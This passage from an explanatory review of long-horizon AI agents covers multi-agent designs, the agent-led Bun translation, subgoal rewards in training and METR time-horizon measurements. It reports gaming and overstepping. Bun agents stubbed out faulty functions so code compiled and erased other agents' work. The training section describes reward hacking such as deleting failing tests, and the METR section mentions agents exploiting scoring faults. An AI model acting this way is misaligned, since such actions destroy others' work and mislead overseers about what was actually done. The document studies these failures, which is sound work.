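where *P* is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The expression reaches zero at a success rate of about 45%. But the margin of error on the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be quite different. The second number also lost its statistical significance when the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once. And a low success rate doesn't mean that more agents will help, as the command-line tasks show. Whether the task has independent parts seems a better guide.

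The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Splitting them among several agents left each with very little, and groups needed many more turns because they had to coordinate. They averaged 28 turns with an orchestrator and 44 in the hybrid arrangement, compared with 7 for one agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens to reason well. This limit may not apply to a developer who can pay for more tokens. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that when groups built web applications, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising beyond that number, so eight is not necessarily the cheapest.

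### Fresh contexts and lossy messages

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with groups of agents, using the same number of thinking tokens for each. It tested five arrangements with Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent did at least as well as the groups unless the researchers damaged its context enough.

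They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Suppose *X* is the source material, *M* a message written from it and *Y* the correct answer. Then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. This makes one agent with all the material the best choice, provided that it can use a long context as well as a short one.

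Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, examine what happens when it can't. If a step fails with probability ε(*c*) when the context holds *c* tokens, they define its loss as

*g*(*c*) = −ln(1 − ε(*c*))

so that the losses of successive steps add up. Handing the work to a fresh agent pays off when the loss avoided by its shorter context, summed over all its steps, is greater than the loss *h* from writing and reading the handoff note. If *g* rises by λ per token and each step adds *k* tokens, the best number of steps per agent is roughly

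√(2*h* / (λ*k*))

Anchan and Sen tested this with a small model, gpt-oss-20b, which had to keep the running balance of an account. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones and identified them only by number. One system used a single agent throughout. The other started a new agent after every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous agent. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right, over 100 ledgers of each length.

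| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate per step rose from 3% with a short context to 71% beyond 36,000 tokens. In a separate measurement, a fresh context avoided a loss of 0.172 over five steps, while the handoff caused a loss of about 0.036, though the handoff estimate was imprecise. The formula gives 4.8 steps per agent, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. They estimate that fresh agents start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions, but they tested nothing shorter than 20 transactions.

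These agents worked one after another, so the gain came entirely from shorter contexts. A single agent that summarises each finished subtask, such as HiAgent, can get much of the same benefit, but it also risks losing information in its summaries.

Who designs the split matters too. Anchan and Sen discuss a 2026 comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which models had to process many investors' transactions buried in long price tables. An expert designed a system that gave each investor separate agents for extracting the data and calculating the result, with ordinary code directing the work. This raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 and cost 16% more than the baseline, which took the most common of several answers. Frameworks that organised the agents automatically gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to five times as much. With the older GPT-4o, the expert's design gained only half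 a point, probably because the model made too many mistakes on the short pieces as well.

### Why groups of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks, which failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. They developed a list of 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 traces and sorted them into three groups:

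| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent ignores part of the task description |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent carries on without asking about an unclear message |
| Verification | 23.5% | An agent approves a wrong result |

Many of these failures also affect single agents, so not all of them are reasons to avoid using several. Some are fairly easy to reduce. For example, one change to a framework's workflow raised its success rate by 9.4%. The models were from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the shares may be different now.

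Checking remains a problem with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, a faulty check appeared in 66% of failed traces but 14% of successful ones, the largest difference for any kind of failure. The pattern was similar for Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes failures among agents that worked together to estimate the probability of events. In one case, a minority of agents had the right answer but abandoned it after the others criticized it. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. An investigator therefore needs the messages between agents as well as each agent's trace.

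### Translating Bun into another language

In May 2026 a group of agents translated Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the work and describes it in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a product of his employer, Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

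The work took 11 days and went through about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at once:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents also worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They translated all 1,448 files in parallel, following the guide.
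4. The compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. The harness grouped these by part of the program and shared them out.
5. Agents fixed failing tests, first on one machine and then on six combinations of operating system and processor.

In most stages, one agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers had separate contexts and saw the change but not the reasoning behind it. They caught several memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

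The agents added about 800,000 lines on 4 May alone, but the version that passed the tests on all six platforms came on 14 May. The agents could translate files in parallel, but the program had to compile before it could run, and run before the tests could give useful results. More agents could speed up each of these stages, but the stages still had to happen in order.

Running many agents in one place caused new problems. Within two minutes of the full translation starting, some agents ran commands that set aside or erased other agents' unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents across four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each, because a separate copy for every agent would have filled the disk. Later, when the goal was to get everything to compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders, which let the code compile without fixing the functions.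 Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

Sumner chose the overall approach, read the agents' output for most of the 11 days and compared parts of the new code with the old. When a mistake recurred, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Before accepting the result, Sumner checked that the tests were really running.

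At list prices, the work cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, began using the new version in June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of it in an installed copy of Claude Code.

The project suited a large group unusually well. The old program showed what every file should do, and the compiler errors divided naturally into small jobs. The tests made more than a million checks and worked on both versions because they were written in a third language, TypeScript. A team building a new product has no such reference. Even so, 19 known faults got through, mostly where similar code behaves differently in the two languages. For example, the Rust version placed a necessary operation inside a debugging check. The compiler removes such checks from the released program,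 so the operation ran in test versions but not in the one users received.

### Whether better models make groups unnecessary

Better models weaken several reasons for using a group. An agent that can reliably use a longer context has less need to hand work over, and Anchan and Sen expect a single agent to outperform a group on more tasks with each generation. Anthropic found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. None of these studies compared one agent with a group on a project the size of Bun, so Sumner's result does not show that 64 agents were the best choice.

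Saving time is a stronger reason to run several agents at once than limited context, since one agent can work through subtasks in turn with a fresh context for each. The Bun translation produced 690 million tokens of output, which would take a single agent 80 days at 100 tokens per second without a pause, even if it made no mistakes. A faster model would shorten that time, but it would also speed up every agent in a group.

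## Training models with intermediate goals

The methods described so far mostly change the harness rather than the model. A developer can also train the model for long tasks, often in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate recorded successful attempts. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. On a long task, it is hard to tell which actions led to the reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

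### Why one final reward teaches slowly

Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the attempt. The model will succeed with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 attempts. An average failed attempt still contains about 45 correct steps, but it receives the same reward of zero as an attempt that got every step wrong.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task. It gives an attempt with reward *r* the score

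*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

and makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is only 4%. In the other 96% of groups all the rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from 400 steps of work.

Suppose the harness can also check the work after the first ten steps. The model passes this checkpoint in 35% of attempts, and 97% of groups contain both passes and failures. Training can start improving the first ten steps immediately.

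The advantage shrinks as the model improves. At 99% accuracy per step, it would complete 61% of attempts, and 98% of groups would contain both successes and failures even with a single final reward. So intermediate rewards aren't always necessary. *WebAgent-R1* describes a way to train web agents with only a pass-or-fail reward.

### Scoring individual steps

A developer can go further and reward every step. Chen and colleagues describe an influential experiment on maths problems, in which a reward model trained to judge each step clearly outperformed one trained to judge only final answers. But the experiment needed 800,000 human labels, and collecting that many for every kind of agent task would be too expensive. Developers can train a model to score steps in place of human labellers, though such models tend to reward steps that look plausible over steps that are correct.

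The benefit depends on how accurate the scores are. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used a grid game in which a program can calculate the exact value of every move. Rewards based on these values helped agents succeed when they had few turns. On tool-use tasks, where nobody can calculate such values, two methods that assign credit in finer detail did about as well as ordinary GRPO when turns were limited. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards for each turn speed up training but need tuning for each algorithm.

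### Training a planner and an executor separately

In *Plan-and-Act*, Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama-3.3-70B to write plans and another to carry them out on websites. When asked to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: open the contributors page, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor turns each step into clicks.

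Training examples for planners are scarce. A typical successful attempt provides eight examples for the executor, one per action, but only one plan. Erdogan and colleagues therefore generated more:

1. An agent attempts new tasks, and a judging model keeps the successful traces.
2. GPT-4o works backwards from each trace to a plan and matches the plan's steps to the actions, so that the plan fits the way the website works.
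3. GPT-4o writes 10,000 similar pairs of requests and plans without visiting the websites, then 5,000 more for the kinds of task on which the system fails.

Both copies learn from these examples by imitation. The table shows success rates on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites.

| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
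| Trained, fixed plan | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

Adding written reasoning to both the planner and the executor raised the best result to 57.6%. An untrained planner made the trained executor worse, probably because its plans did not suit the websites. Training the planner helped more than collecting more data for the executor. Without a planner, nearly doubling the executor's training examples added only 0.6 points. But a planner that writes a new plan after every action also makes many of the executor's decisions, so the 44.2% result does not show that execution needs little training.

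*A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) adds a filter to this kind of training. It tests each plan with a strong and a weak executor and discards any plan that makes either perform worse than it would without one. *HiPER* instead trains planning and execution together with reinforcement learning.

### MiRA

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe MiRA, a Google DeepMind method that turns subgoals into rewards. They had found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its attempts on WebArena-Lite, often repeating the same actions. MiRA works as follows:

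1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes subgoals for each task, guided by two examples for each type of website. If the task is to review a to-do list on GitLab and open the first item, the subgoals are to log in, open the list, review it and open the item.
2. The agent attempts the task. One model judges whether it reached the final goal, and another checks when it completed each subgoal.
3. Software converts the successful attempts into progress labels between 0 and 1, which rise steadily from one subgoal to the next.
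4. A further model, the potential critic, learns to predict these labels from the goal, the earlier actions and the current page.
5. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives the final reward *r* plus a reward for the predicted progress *P* made at each step:

*r′* = *r* + α[*P*(next state) − *P*(current state)]

where α sets the size of the progress reward.

Suppose an agent completes three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6 and finishes the task at step 9. The progress label is 0.33 at step 2, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.67 at step 4. It reaches 1 only at step 9, so the agent still gets credit for its actions after the last subgoal.

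The share of subgoals an attempt completes is a good but imperfect guide to whether it succeeds. Ranking attempts by this share places a successful attempt above a failed one 84% of the time. Still, 21% of the attempts that completed every subgoal failed, and 40% of the successful attempts skipped at least one.

MiRA raised the open-weight model Gemma3-12B from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about two thirds of the gain, bringing the model to 30.9% before reinforcement learning began. Six rounds of reinforcement learning, with new tasks based on earlier failures, added the other 12 points.

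Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method. Without the potential critic, the success rate levelled off at about 35%, so the subgoal rewards contributed roughly eight points, or 13 tasks. MiRA estimates the value of an action partly from the next step and partly from the rewards in the rest of the attempt. When it used only the next step, the success rate fell to about 25% early in training, then recovered to just over 37%. With a different rule for updating the model, the final success rate was about 33%.

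Wang and colleagues give 38.4% as the previous best result for an open model, but Erdogan and colleagues had already reported 57.6% on the same benchmark with a model almost six times as large. MiRA's result is therefore strong for a small model but not a record for open models.

### Training on one decision at a time

Long attempts are also slow to generate and take a lot of computation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories avoided them in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* by turning each step of an expert's trace into a separate question. The model sees one state, proposes an action, and earns a reward if the action matches the expert's. The expert was a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers kept only its successful traces with the fewest steps.

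They also proved a limit on how far this training can reduce success over a whole task:

*P*_after ≥ *P*_before − 4δ(*T* − *t*)

Here *P* is the probability of finishing in the fewest possible steps, *T* − *t* is the number of steps left, and δ limits how much the model's behavior can differ between a new state and a similar training state. The model must match the expert at every step to finish in the fewest steps, so each remaining step can add as much as 4δ to the loss.

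The right-hand side is lower than the original success rate, so the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement. With δ at 0.01 and ten steps left, it allows the success rate to fall by 40 percentage points. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concluded that the success rate could not fall, but they relied on the stronger assumption that gains on the expert's states carry over to every other state.

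The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to cook three recipes in a simulated kitchen. They measured each success rate on ten new kitchen layouts, trying each layout three times.

| Model | Burger | Cheeseburger | Double cheeseburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, imitation only | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 1.5B, imitation and single-step rewards | 73% | 70% | 30% |
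| 14B, prompted only | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 70B expert, prompted only | 53% | 73% | 20% |

The 14-billion-parameter model had no training on these recipes, so its low scores do not show that the method makes up for a difference in size. Imitation alone is a fairer comparison, and the single-step rewards improved on it for all three recipes. The skills transferred only to easier tasks. The model trained on double cheeseburgers made half of the ordinary burgers, while the one trained on ordinary burgers never completed either of the other two recipes.

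Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) also found that single-turn training carried over to conversations with several turns, in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. But their reasoning problems included all the necessary information at the start, and agents' tasks often don't.

Training on whole attempts seems to teach a model how to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same intermediate states before and after such training. The trained version chose the better action in only 47% of programming states and 43% of grid game states. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, these figures rose to 67% and 66%. An expert's shortest successful traces contain few mistakes, so single-step training on them probably teaches less about recovery.

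However, recovery takes extra turns. With a quarter of the usual turn limit, the trained model solved 29% of the programming tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 34% before training. With the full limit, it solved 59%, compared with 48% before training. Varying the limit during training raised the trained model's results to 38% with the reduced limit and 61% with the full limit.

### Collecting rewards without reaching the goal

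An agent that earns a reward every time it completes a subgoal may learn to complete the same one repeatedly. If a coding agent earned a point whenever it made a failing test pass, it could break and repair the same line of code indefinitely.

Rewarding the change in progress prevents this. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use the reward

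*F* = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where Φ measures progress and γ is a discount that makes later rewards worth slightly less. If γ is 1, an agent that moves from 0.4 to 0.6 and back gains 0.2 and then loses it. Over *T* steps the discounted rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

because all the terms in between cancel. Zhang and colleagues use a theorem that such rewards don't change which behaviour is best. For attempts of limited length, the last state must also have the same Φ however the attempt ends. Otherwise an agent can keep a reward for stopping near the goal.

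MiRA follows this idea only loosely, because its measure of progress is a model's prediction that changes during training. It has two other safeguards. The part that predicts overall success learns only from final results, and the progress labels come only from successful attempts. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, because the progress reward still affects how the agent's behaviour changes.

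After training with MiRA, the agent's rate of getting stuck fell from about 33% to 21%, but its rate of stopping with a wrong result rose to about 31%. The subgoal rewards may not have caused this rise, because Wang and colleagues saw the same tendency in all their trained agents. They point out that training strongly rewards successful endings, and that the judging model often accepts an attempt that reaches the right page without checking the answer.

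*StructRL* (Yin, Woo and colleagues, 2026) trains robots with rewards for subgoals. Each subgoal earns a reward only once, and only after the subgoals it depends on are complete. For example, a robot packing a lunch box earns nothing for closing the box before the food is inside. A subgoal completed at the pace of the human demonstrations earns 0.3 points, while completing the whole task at that pace earns 2. On simulated kitchen tasks, this method raised a robot model's success rate to 49.1%, compared with 41.5% for the best competing method.

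These robots worked in a simulator, where software can check directly whether an apple is in a box. None of the designs helps if the check is wrong. For example, a coding agent that is rewarded when all tests pass can still get the reward by deleting a failing test.

### How much depends on the model and how much on the harness

Researchers can separate the two by holding one fixed and changing the other. The first three rows of the table come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) and cover SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The last two come from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) and cover other results.

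| Held fixed | What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8% to 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Several harnesses | 33.6% to 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 or 4.5 | Three harnesses | 73.2% to 77.6% |
| The harness SEAL | Six leading models | 41.0% to 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A coding harness or a general one | 68% or 34% |

The harness can therefore matter more than the model when the models are similar and one harness suits the work badly. Among established coding harnesses, the choice seems to matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate harnesses helped weak models more than strong ones. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses. Its results support this on one measure of success, where stronger models varied less between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but on another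 measure the correlation was slightly positive (0.16).

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three recent open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, while the choice of model explained 2.7% and the choice of harness 0.3%. The harness had a larger effect on the number of tokens used. The model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

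An agent's ability can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the harness, because some models suit some harnesses better than others. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude beat GPT on command-line tasks in one harness but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. Models started almost all repairs themselves, so the result often depended on whether the harness reported a failure in a form the model could use. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models.

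The harness's effect also depends on the type of task. *MedicalHarness* (2026) tested five models on medical tasks. The harness had about a fifth as much effect as the model on tool use, but almost two thirds as much on tasks that relied on memory. Among the three main models, the harness mattered more than the model on the memory tasks. Long tasks often depend on stored information, so the harness may matter more for them than the coding results suggest.

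## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Users cannot infer from a 77% score on a set of software bugs whether an agent can manage a week's work. METR, the research organisation whose data Ord analysed, addresses this by measuring an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a specified chance of completing.

### How METR calculates a horizon

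METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays experienced software engineers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one expert takes two hours, another takes eight and a third fails, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
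2. METR chooses a harness with the help of a few practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger test set.
3. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a fault in the scoring instead of doing the work, and METR corrects those scores.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

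The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* / 4^(1/*k*).

Suppose an agent and a later version of it attempt the same five tasks, each four times as long as the one before.

| Human time | Successes in 6 runs | Curve predicts | Later version | Curve predicts |
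|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 98% | 6 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 87% | 5 | 81% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 50% | 3 | 60% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% | 1 | 34% |
| 64 hours | 0 | 2% | 2 | 16% |

For the first version, the results are most likely if *h* = 4 hours and *k* ≈ 1.4, which gives an 80% horizon of about 89 minutes. The later version does better on the longest task and equally well on the others. Its 50% horizon rises to 6.8 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 65 minutes. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so flattening it to fit the successes at 64 hours also lowers its predictions for short tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges this problem in a January note on the limits of its method and says a more flexible curve would be better.

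*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes METR's first tests, in which the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What a horizon does not mean

An agent with a 40-hour horizon typically works for much less than 40 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long running time is also not evidence of a long horizon. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day in October. This was possible because they ran several agents at once, and the figure measures activity rather than finished work.

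A horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent could take over. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The experts who set the human times are new to each task, so someone who regularly works on the same code might finish a "four-hour" task in much less time.

A model with a 50% success rate across a group of tasks may succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts per task would solve 98% of the tasks at least once, but six attempts by GPT-5 solved only about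 two thirds. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Trying again therefore helps less than one would expect from the average success rate.

### From one hour to a working week

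In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the test set from 170 to 228 tasks. On this set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was one hour and Claude Opus 4.5's was 5 hours 20 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

The estimates became less precise as agents approached the limit of the test. The set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest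 software tasks in June, it could no longer put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and published the new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a factor of 3.3 at the older doubling time of seven months.

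### Why a task must not split easily

METR counts something as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Looking for a few facts in ten million words is not a long task either, because many agents could each search a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

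The horizon therefore measures the work that remains difficult after a task is broken into steps. To judge whether an agent can handle a project, a developer should look at the largest piece that cannot be split, rather than the total hours. The translation of Bun would have taken three engineers about a year, but most of it consisted of separate files and compiler errors. The same applies to misuse. Writing 10,000 comments for fake accounts is a short task repeated many times, so a short horizon does not protect against it.

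Cotra doubts that the measure will stay meaningful for very long tasks. Debugging one failing test is very hard to split among several people, because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they constantly affect one another. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always has to be. If long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces.

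Cotra thinks dividing a large project into small tasks probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, which would exclude the time added only by having one person do everything.

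### Tasks that need judgment

The November update also included tasks that software cannot score. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the test designs useful. But it also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings are probably the better guide because they are in METR's own words. By that measure, models have improved at designing tests but only just reach an acceptable standard.

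Training is one likely reason for the weakness. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a program can quickly check whether code passes its tests or a calculation is right. If a model proposes a new research direction, it may take months to find out whether the idea was good, and experts may still disagree.

METR noticed a related problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on an open-ended research task. The model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better at tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks, but still thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, though METR was not certain.

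There is not yet a reliable trend line for hard-to-check tasks, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends for them to remain difficult to establish. The 3.6-month doubling time describes work with clear criteria, so a developer should not apply it to tasks such as choosing a product strategy.

### Criticisms of the measurement

METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a human as exact, although the figure may come from one or two attempts or from a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats the analysis with this uncertainty included, which widens the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, since successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that some experts fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change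 a horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times were wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon would be wrong by that factor too, but the estimated growth rate would not change. The estimated growth rate would be too low if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility.

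METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the 228 tasks in the older set. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily outside that range. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their more flexible curves predicted success better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

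They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and the result almost matched METR's horizons. METR's chart therefore seems to compare models well even where the minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could include another flat or unusually steep stretch, so on the new test set, a doubling from 20 to 40 hours may not represent the same progress as a doubling from two to four.

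For other kinds of task, the time humans need may be only weakly related to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation for questions about videos, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and concludes that horizons summarise results on one benchmark and are not fixed properties of a model. It also fits an exponential decay curve, as in the constant-failure-rate model, and gets similar model rankings and horizons.

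As the older test set became too easy, METR's results depended more on how it analysed the data. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable curves fit the older data equally well but give very different forecasts. The same post argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten. A forecast that extends the doubling time for several years therefore depends on an assumption that the data cannot test.

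**Fixed success rates.** METR uses the same 50% success rate for every task length, but people also fail more often on longer tasks. If experts completed 30% of the tasks of a certain length and an agent completed 40%, the agent would do better than the experts, yet its 50% horizon would be shorter than those tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore argues that METR's figures understate progress towards human performance. Its author agrees that METR needs better human results for such a comparison, since contractors who don't know a project may fail at work that its regular engineers would finish.

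Developers train their models heavily on coding and mathematics, which resemble METR's tasks. METR keeps some tasks private so that models are less likely to have memorised the answers, but developers can still train on similar work. METR points to similar exponential trends in other fields. A critic writing at Transformer replies that those benchmarks have the same faults: annotators guessed how long many of the tasks take humans, the tasks are unrealistic, and leading developers train for them too. If so, agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems. The improvement on these tasks is still real, but it may not carry over to work that models haven't been trained for.

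### Tidy tasks and messy work

The largest disagreement is over how well METR's tasks represent ordinary work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found much lower performance on less structured tasks. METR later found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison from inside a company. It estimates how often agents completed tasks delegated by OpenAI's researchers without anyone stepping in, and The Rundown AI reports these figures:

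| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Better models may not be the only reason for the rise, since the researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running trained models).

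A success rate just under 50% on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon far shorter than a working week. Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

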